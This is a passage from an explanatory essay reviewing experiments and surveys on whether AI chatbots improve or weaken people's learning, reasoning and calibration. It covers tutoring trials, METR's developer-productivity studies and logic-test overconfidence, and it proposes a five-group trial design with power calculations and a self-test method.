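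The guarded chatbot raised students' practice grades by 127% compared with the control group, while the plain chatbot raised them by 48%. In the exam without AI, the safeguards removed most of the harm that the plain chatbot had done, which is a much smaller benefit than the practice grades would suggest.

A physics course at Harvard produced a more favourable result. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes an experiment by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues with 194 students. Each student had one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, in groups with an instructor. Half had the AI lesson first. Students averaged 4.4 on tests after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor and felt more engaged and motivated.

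The comparison was demanding because the class already used research-backed teaching methods. But the tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers wrote instructions for every lesson and refined them to make the tutor behave like an experienced teacher. Students could also work at their own pace, which Kestin and Miller consider one of the tutor's advantages. No group worked through the same lesson at home without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor's replies. It also tested students on single lessons, so it doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

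Other experiments with guided help have had mixed results:

- *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The 274 participants were spread over several groups and four subject areas.
- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to get their next attempt right. On a later test, the most encouraging gains came when students also had to get three answers in a row right, but these gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised.
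- OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports "promising gains" from research on ChatGPT's study mode. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* points out that students gained in microeconomics but not in neuroscience.

The first of these suggests that people can learn from an explanation they didn't write, as Bisra and colleagues also found when they pooled studies. A student can follow the steps in a worked solution and try them on another problem, though someone who types "answer?" may never look at the steps.

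The Hechinger Report describes a trial in Taiwan in which students learned Python better when software chose problems of suitable difficulty for them than when they followed a fixed sequence. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the trial shows the value of well-chosen problems but isn't evidence that the chatbot itself helped.

Contractor and Reyes found that even an ordinary chatbot can leave students better off when they ask it to explain concepts. Similarly, an explanation of what `range` does could help the programmer write another loop next week, whereas a corrected line of code for the prices might not.

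### Better answers at Bocconi

In August 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI published *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues). This larger experiment, with 1,053 first-year university students, had a positive result but measured something else. Two of the authors are at OpenAI, a third worked there during the project, and a fourth was a paid contractor for the company.

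The students were asked to write up to 180 words of advice on how a university could get its alumni to notice and use its merchandise shop. Only some could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the classes had first played a short game that taught causal reasoning. It trained students to describe a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and name conditions under which it would fail. The other classes played a similar game without the reasoning instruction.

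Master's students then marked the advice from 1 to 5. Students who had neither ChatGPT nor the training averaged 2.09, and ChatGPT raised the average by 0.86 points. It also brought the students' advice closer to that of three experts. Part of the improvement came from clearer logic and more ideas, but about half remained after the researchers accounted for these and for writing style.

Training in causal reasoning did not raise marks, but students who received it explained more of the mechanisms behind their proposals, were more likely to say what would prove those proposals wrong, and came up with more varied ideas. Markers tended to give lower marks to advice with these features. A student who explains why a discount might fail has arguably reasoned better than one who lists five standard promotions, but the marking scheme favoured the list.

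All of these results measure how students performed with ChatGPT, because the researchers did not test them again without it. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students learned anything or just got better text. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the findings as what students "gain" from ChatGPT, which is true of their marks on this assignment.

The training is more relevant to rubber ducking than ChatGPT's effect on marks, since it taught students to explain their reasons. Among students who could use ChatGPT, those who had been trained still produced more varied ideas. Asirvatham and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep using a skill even when a model could do the work. But the researchers had told trained students to apply what they had learned. Some may have done so by asking ChatGPT for mechanisms and possible objections, and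 the finished advice doesn't show whether these came from the student or from ChatGPT.

### The essay study

Many people who worry about the effects of chatbots on thinking cite Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), which recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays. According to park.by's *Does the use of AI harm critical thinking?* (2026), the study divided 54 people from Boston, aged 18 to 39, into three groups. One wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine, and one with neither. The researchers found the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group.

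That result describes people while they had help. Someone who lets ChatGPT write part of an essay does less of the work, so a difference in brain activity is expected and doesn't show that they have lost any ability. A fourth session bears on unaided performance, because people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, while people who had written alone used it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, split between these two groups.

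The study's term for the possible harm is "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think less well later. Liu and colleagues ran larger experiments partly because they considered earlier work, including this study, limited by small samples. Their experiments, which did not use brain recordings, offer better evidence of this kind of loss, though only over a few minutes.

### Who did the explaining

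The clearest losses occurred when people could get an answer without explaining anything. Liu's participants needed to type only one word to get a ready-made solution. Bastani's plain chatbot would solve a problem for any student who asked. On ALEKS, students could use the word problem itself as the prompt.

The people judging news items did a little more, because they had to give a verdict before the chatbot replied and could then defend it. But the chatbot did much of the arguing, and people agreed with it more often as the weeks went by. Students had to do more work with Kestin's tutor and Bastani's guarded one, but both tutors gave guidance on problems that a teacher had chosen. Someone talking to a rubber duck has to work out what the problem is.

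So these studies provide little evidence about a person who writes out what the loop should do, what it does instead, and why they subtracted one. The self-explanation studies that Bisra and colleagues pooled are closer to that case, but they didn't include a language model that could reply.

In experiments by Jin, Chen, Uchida and their colleagues, students taught a language model and later took a test. The results were mostly favourable, but the experiments had only 79 participants in all, compared with 1,222 in Liu's. The evidence that receiving answers can weaken unaided performance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that explaining a problem to a model can improve it.

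## How to measure whether the aid improves reasoning

The fourth premise of the rubber duck argument is that the gain from talking to a model is real and not only felt. Most people who say that a chatbot clears their head have no evidence beyond that feeling. Researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on it, and with programmers they can time the work.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The tasks were bug fixes and other improvements to large software projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed the tasks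 in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had saved them 20%. But tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

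The programmers had recorded their own times, so their notes contained evidence of the slowdown. But they did each task only once, with AI or without, so no single task could reveal it. They misjudged how AI affected their speed, although they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long (the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

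The study measured speed rather than reasoning, and its sample of 16 people was small. But programmers can check their speed with a clock, while people have no equally simple way to check whether a conversation improved their reasoning. Their impressions of that improvement are therefore unlikely to be more reliable than programmers' impressions of their own speed.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which it had started the previous August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now cut the time by 18%, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers it cut the time by 4%, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. (*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, says the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged, but it went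 from 19% slower to 18% faster.)

METR thinks AI saved more time than it measured, because programmers avoided being assigned to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for this reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more AI was helping. The estimated speedup rose to 20% when *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used assumptions that favour AI to fill in the missing tasks and programmers.

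The first trial had the same weakness. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Anyone running such a trial therefore has to record which problems people leave out, as well as what happens on the rest.

A person can also be right about their own work and miss the problems it causes for someone else. *Vibe Coding* describes data from 22,000 programmers whose individual gains from AI persisted, but code review time, bugs per programmer and failures per change all grew several times faster.

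### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own performance on logic questions. The 246 American participants answered 20 questions from the entrance test for US law schools. ChatGPT was available beside each question, and they had to send it at least one message before answering. Afterwards, they estimated how many questions they had got right, how many they would have got right without AI, and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone.

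The researchers took the true score without AI from an earlier study in which 3,543 other people had answered the same questions. They also ran ChatGPT on the questions 100 times.

| Out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| People with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| People without it | 11.61 | 9.45 |
| Benefit of ChatGPT | 4.89 | 3.53 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.74 | 13.65 |

ChatGPT improved people's scores, but by less than they thought. They overestimated their assisted score by about 3.5 points. Roughly 2.2 of these points came from overrating how well they would have done alone, and only 1.4 from overrating what ChatGPT added. The split is approximate because the people in the earlier study may have been better or worse at logic than those in this one.

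The last row may explain the rest of the error. People thought ChatGPT would get nearly 18 questions right. If they mostly followed its answers, it was sensible to conclude that they had got 16 or 17 right themselves. They may have misjudged the model more than their own thinking. People who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

Working through the questions didn't make participants' estimates more accurate either. Before they started, they expected to answer 15.96 questions correctly on average, and their estimate afterwards was slightly further from their actual score.

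Without AI, the people who do worst on these questions usually overestimate themselves most. This pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, disappeared among people with ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people without tools can judge their ability partly from what they produce. A beginner with AI can produce something that looks like an expert's work, so they can no longer learn much about their own ability from it.

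A second study by Fernandes and colleagues, with 452 people, had the same result. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, so people had a reason to estimate honestly.

In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) later gave 559 people ten of these logic questions and a model that got half of them right. Some people saw only the model's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and others saw its full reasoning before they could reveal the answer. The summaries made people trust the model more and enjoy using it more, but did not change their scores. People who saw the full reasoning did worse, though that reasoning came from a different model and may have been harder to follow.

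All three groups overestimated their scores, the full-reasoning group most of all, and people who enjoyed the interaction more tended to overestimate more. The researchers recommend that chatbots ask for the user's reasoning before showing the chatbot's, but their experiment didn't test this. They had designed the full-reasoning display to encourage people to settle on a tentative answer first, but didn't require them to write anything down.

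Students' ratings of AI tutors may be a poor measure of how much they learn. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students rate smooth conversation and immediate answers highly because ease feels like understanding, even though both can remove the effort they learn from.

### What surveys can show

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask whether AI helps people think, and they can cover people and kinds of work that an experiment can't. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question about value. METR thinks the figure for speed is higher partly because people use AI for things that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as building an interactive display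 of their data.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents said in at least two answers that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Surveys about critical thinking have an additional problem, because respondents must use their critical thinking to assess it. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, summarises a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers who use AI at work. Those more confident in AI reported less critical thinking. They also described a shift from solving problems to checking the model's output and fitting it into their work.

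This shows how people experience their work, but not that they reason worse, because people who trust a reliable model may be right to check it less. To find out whether they check too little, researchers would have to know how often the model was wrong and whether people noticed.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated their agreement with statements about their use of AI, their trust in it and their habits of thought. Students who used AI one standard deviation more than average scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the desire to understand why things work. These relationships were no weaker among students with more experience of AI or more years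 at university.

Some of the paper's confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so the exact sizes of the reported associations are doubtful. A larger problem is the direction of cause. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that routine use weakens students' habits of thought, but students who never liked reflecting may use AI more. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they found only associations. The survey also relied on students' descriptions of their own habits, which may not show whether a student could find the missing price in the loop.

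### How to measure overconfidence

Researchers can use people's feelings about their reasoning more directly by comparing them with the results. If people say how sure they are of each answer, from 0 to 100%, then

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of answers that are correct.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are correct. A programmer who is 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 20 points. A negative difference means the programmer is underconfident.

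A difference of zero between average confidence and accuracy does not prove good calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a programmer is 90% sure of five answers and gets three right, then is 50% sure of five others and gets four right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 70%, but they do better when they are less sure. Researchers therefore also have to check whether people are right more often when they are more confident.

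In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot gave wrong answers to about half of the puzzles. People without the chatbot had an average confidence of 65.3% and got 45.8% right, so they were overconfident by 19.5 points. People with it had an average confidence of 77.0% and got about 51% right, so they were overconfident by about 26 points.

The chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by nearly 12, so overconfidence rose by roughly 6. Based on the published margins for each figure, that rise is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so it could be due to chance. People also rated their confidence only once for the whole set of puzzles, and a 77 on the slider may not mean they expected to get 77% right.

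Overconfidence also depends on how good the model is. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had otherwise behaved the same way, they would have scored about 67%. With their confidence still at 77%, they would have been overconfident by 10 points, about half as much as people working alone. The gap would have shrunk because the better model raised their scores, even though they were no better at judging their own answers.

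A trial should measure calibration again when participants solve new problems without the model. If they are better calibrated on these problems, the improvement does not depend on access to the model.

### A trial with five groups

No experiment described so far separates the effects of putting a problem into words, having a listener and getting a reply. Park and colleagues compared chatbots with a diary, and Parreira and colleagues compared a nodding robot with a rubber duck, but neither experiment included a later test or a group that thought in silence. A trial that randomly assigned people to five groups could include both.

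Participants would all know some Python and would get the same short programs, each with a bug to find and explain. One group would think in silence. A second would write out each problem on a blank page, and a third would send the same kind of write-up to a program that only acknowledges it, with replies like "go on". A fourth would write to a model that asks questions, and a fifth to a model that gives answers. A week later, all five groups would look for bugs in new programs without help.

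The scores below are invented. They are the percentage of bugs that the average person in each group explains correctly.

| Group | During the session | A week later, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 50 |
| Blank page | 55 | 54 |
| Acknowledging program | 55 | 54 |
| Questioning model | 60 | 57 |
| Answering model | 80 | 46 |

Each effect is the difference between two groups:

| Effect | Subtraction | During the session | A week later, alone |
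|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation effect | Blank page minus silence | +5 | +4 |
| Listener effect | Acknowledging program minus blank page | 0 | 0 |
| Reply effect, questions | Questioning model minus acknowledging program | +5 | +3 |
| Reply effect, answers | Answering model minus acknowledging program | +25 | −8 |

In this made-up case, a trial that compared the questioning model only with silence would show a lasting gain of 7 points from the model, although people could have gained 4 of those points with a blank page. The answering model would score far higher in a trial that measured only performance during the session, and probably in a satisfaction survey too.

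The explanations need to be equally good in every group that writes. To help with this, the researchers could tell everyone who writes to a program that it may acknowledge their explanation, ask a question or give the answer, and have it reply only after they send a full explanation. On the first problem, explanations could then differ between the groups receiving these three kinds of reply only by chance. By the fifth or sixth problem, people who receive answers may have noticed that the answer comes whatever they write, and begun to explain less. Graders could measure this by scoring each explanation without knowing who wrote it or when. If explanations got worse only in that group, part of its later loss would come from explaining less.

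A trial that makes people explain a problem can't show whether they would explain it on their own. A sixth group could therefore use an ordinary chatbot however they liked. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. He also recommends controlling the model's correctness on the question being tested and leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. In this trial, the researchers could measure over-reliance by making the answering model give wrong answers about a few randomly chosen bugs.

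Studies should let participants answer "I don't know", because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stop saying it when AI offers them an answer.

### How many people the trial needs

Researchers express an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a 6-point improvement is an effect of 0.3. Chance alone will make the groups' scores differ, usually by more when the groups are small.

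With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. An observed difference usually counts as statistically reliable if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a trial to reach that mark 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If *d* is the effect, then *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives

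*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

| People in each group | Smallest effect found 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.72 |
| 94 | 0.41 |
| 175 | 0.30 |
| 393 | 0.20 |

To detect an effect of 0.3, each group needs 175 people, or 875 for the five-group trial. The 94 per group in the table would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 0.41 that Bisra and colleagues found for self-explanation when both groups took about the same time.

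Fernandes and colleagues planned for 190 people in each group after calculating how many they needed. Many experiments on chatbots are far smaller. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each group that answered law school logic questions had 20 people, and Parreira's experiment with a robot had about 30.

If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with 30 people in each group will miss it about four times out of five. When the trial does detect the effect, its estimate will be too large, because the observed difference has to reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If only the successful small studies are published, a modest aid can therefore look impressive. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments in which students taught a language model, since the largest had 41 people.

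The five-group trial would need many participants to detect the benefits in the invented scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 8-point loss from the model's answers is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which a trial with about 100 people in each group would usually detect. Detecting the 4-point gain from articulation would take about 390 people in each group, and detecting the 3-point gain from the model's questions would take about 700. A trial with 175 in each group would probably detect the harm and miss both benefits, and a careless reader might conclude that only the harm was real.

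Researchers can run the trial with fewer people if they test everyone beforehand and adjust for the scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, the trial needs only about half as many people. Checking four effects instead of one requires more people, because correcting for the higher chance of a false positive makes each effect harder to detect. With a standard correction, each group would need about 250 people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations without adjusting for the earlier scores.

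The earlier test is also the right place to exclude people who aren't trying, which would avoid the lopsided exclusions in Liu and colleagues' first experiment.

### Time, grading and later tests

Explaining a bug in writing takes longer than copying a corrected line, so the researchers need a rule about time. The simplest rule is to give everyone ten minutes per program and let nobody move on early, but then people can't use the time that the answering model saves them, which is much of its appeal. The researchers could instead fix the length of the whole session and let people who finish early work on more programs. The two rules suit different practical questions, so the researchers should choose one before they see any results.

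The people who grade the explanations should not know which group wrote them, but a fluent answer with numbered headings may reveal that the writer used the chatbot. To reduce this risk, the researchers could close the chat after each problem and ask everyone to write two sentences about what was wrong with the program and why. This also makes it harder for people to get credit for the model's reasoning.

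The later test needs new problems, because people can remember an answer without understanding it. One question could ask for the same kind of loop with a list of customers. Another could ask, without any code, how many posts a straight 100-metre fence needs if they stand ten metres apart. The correct answer is 11, because there is a post at each end, though 10 is tempting. A programmer who understands why counting goes wrong by one at the edges may get this right, but memorising a correction to `range` won't help. Researchers should randomly assign problems to the session or the test, so that one set isn't easier by accident.

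Scores on a test given straight after the session can reflect tiredness and annoyance at losing the model as well as learning. Those feelings are less likely to affect a second test a week or more later. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT freely while learning did substantially worse on assessments weeks later. They also cite Kreijkes and colleagues, who found that secondary school students who relied on AI-written notes thought the work was easier but remembered less than those who made their own. Some people will not return for a later test, so the researchers should check whether the dropout rate differs between groups.

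### Decisions with no right answer

Researchers can test parts of a person's reasoning even when the person can't look up the correct answer later, as when deciding whether to take a job in another city.

Researchers can ask people to turn a decision into forecasts. Someone who favours accepting a job offer could write that there is an 80% chance they will still see their old friends at least once a month next spring. When spring comes, the researchers square the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the person does see their friends that often, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Forecasts that are confident but wrong raise the average over many forecasts, known as the Brier score. This score can't show whether refusing the job would have been better, because researchers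 can't observe what would have happened.

For a quarrel between two brothers, researchers could test consistency without deciding who is right. They would write two accounts of the same dispute with the same facts, one told by each brother, and give each participant one account to discuss as if it were their own. If both groups end up more convinced that the brother whose account they were given is right after talking to a model than after writing on a blank page, the model has made them more partial. At least one group must have moved in the wrong direction, since at most one brother can be more in the right than the other.

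Graders can also count the considerations that a person raises before the model does, but a long list isn't necessarily good reasoning. The marking scheme in the Bocconi experiment favoured lists. To avoid this, graders should decide in advance what counts as a good reason, and score some cases in which one consideration outweighs all the others.

Asking people months later whether they are happy with their decision is less informative. They may be pleased because they were lucky or have got used to the new city.

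### A test to run on yourself

Alam's *PAUSE* is a free questionnaire for people who wonder how AI is affecting their thinking. Respondents report how often they gave various kinds of work to AI in the last two weeks, and do a short exercise in spotting the flaw in a claim. The results can describe how someone uses AI, but they can't measure whether that use improves reasoning. Alam presents the questionnaire as an aid to reflection and says there is no evidence yet that it is reliable or valid.

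One person can get closer to an answer by borrowing METR's method and letting a coin choose the aid for each problem:

1. When you are stuck, write one sentence that states the problem. Then flip a coin to choose between a notebook and the model. If you would refuse to use the notebook for this problem, leave it out before you flip, and keep a count of the ones you leave out.
2. Spend three minutes writing down what should happen, what happens instead and why you think so. Do this in the notebook or in your first message to the model.
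3. Continue with the same aid for another seven minutes.
4. Write down your answer, how sure you are of it from 0 to 100%, and how helpful the session felt from 1 to 5.
5. When you find out whether the answer was right, record that too.
6. A week later, explain the solution from memory and try a similar problem without help. Ask a friend to choose the problem and mark your work without knowing which aid you used.

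The test ends after 20 problems with each aid, even if the results look good sooner. You then compare the aids on how often you were right in the session, how often you were right a week later, and how overconfident you were. If the sessions you rated 5 for helpfulness didn't lead to better results a week later than the ones you rated 2, your own feeling about what helps isn't worth trusting.

Forty problems are enough to detect only a large difference. If you solve 12 of 20 later problems after using the notebook and 16 of 20 after using the model, the gap could easily be luck. If you solve 8 and 16, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test compares single sessions, so it can't detect a slow change in your ability that affects both sets of problems equally. Because you write an explanation either way, it also measures only what the model adds to a notebook. To measure the effect of the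 writing itself, you could flip the coin between the notebook and ten minutes of silence.
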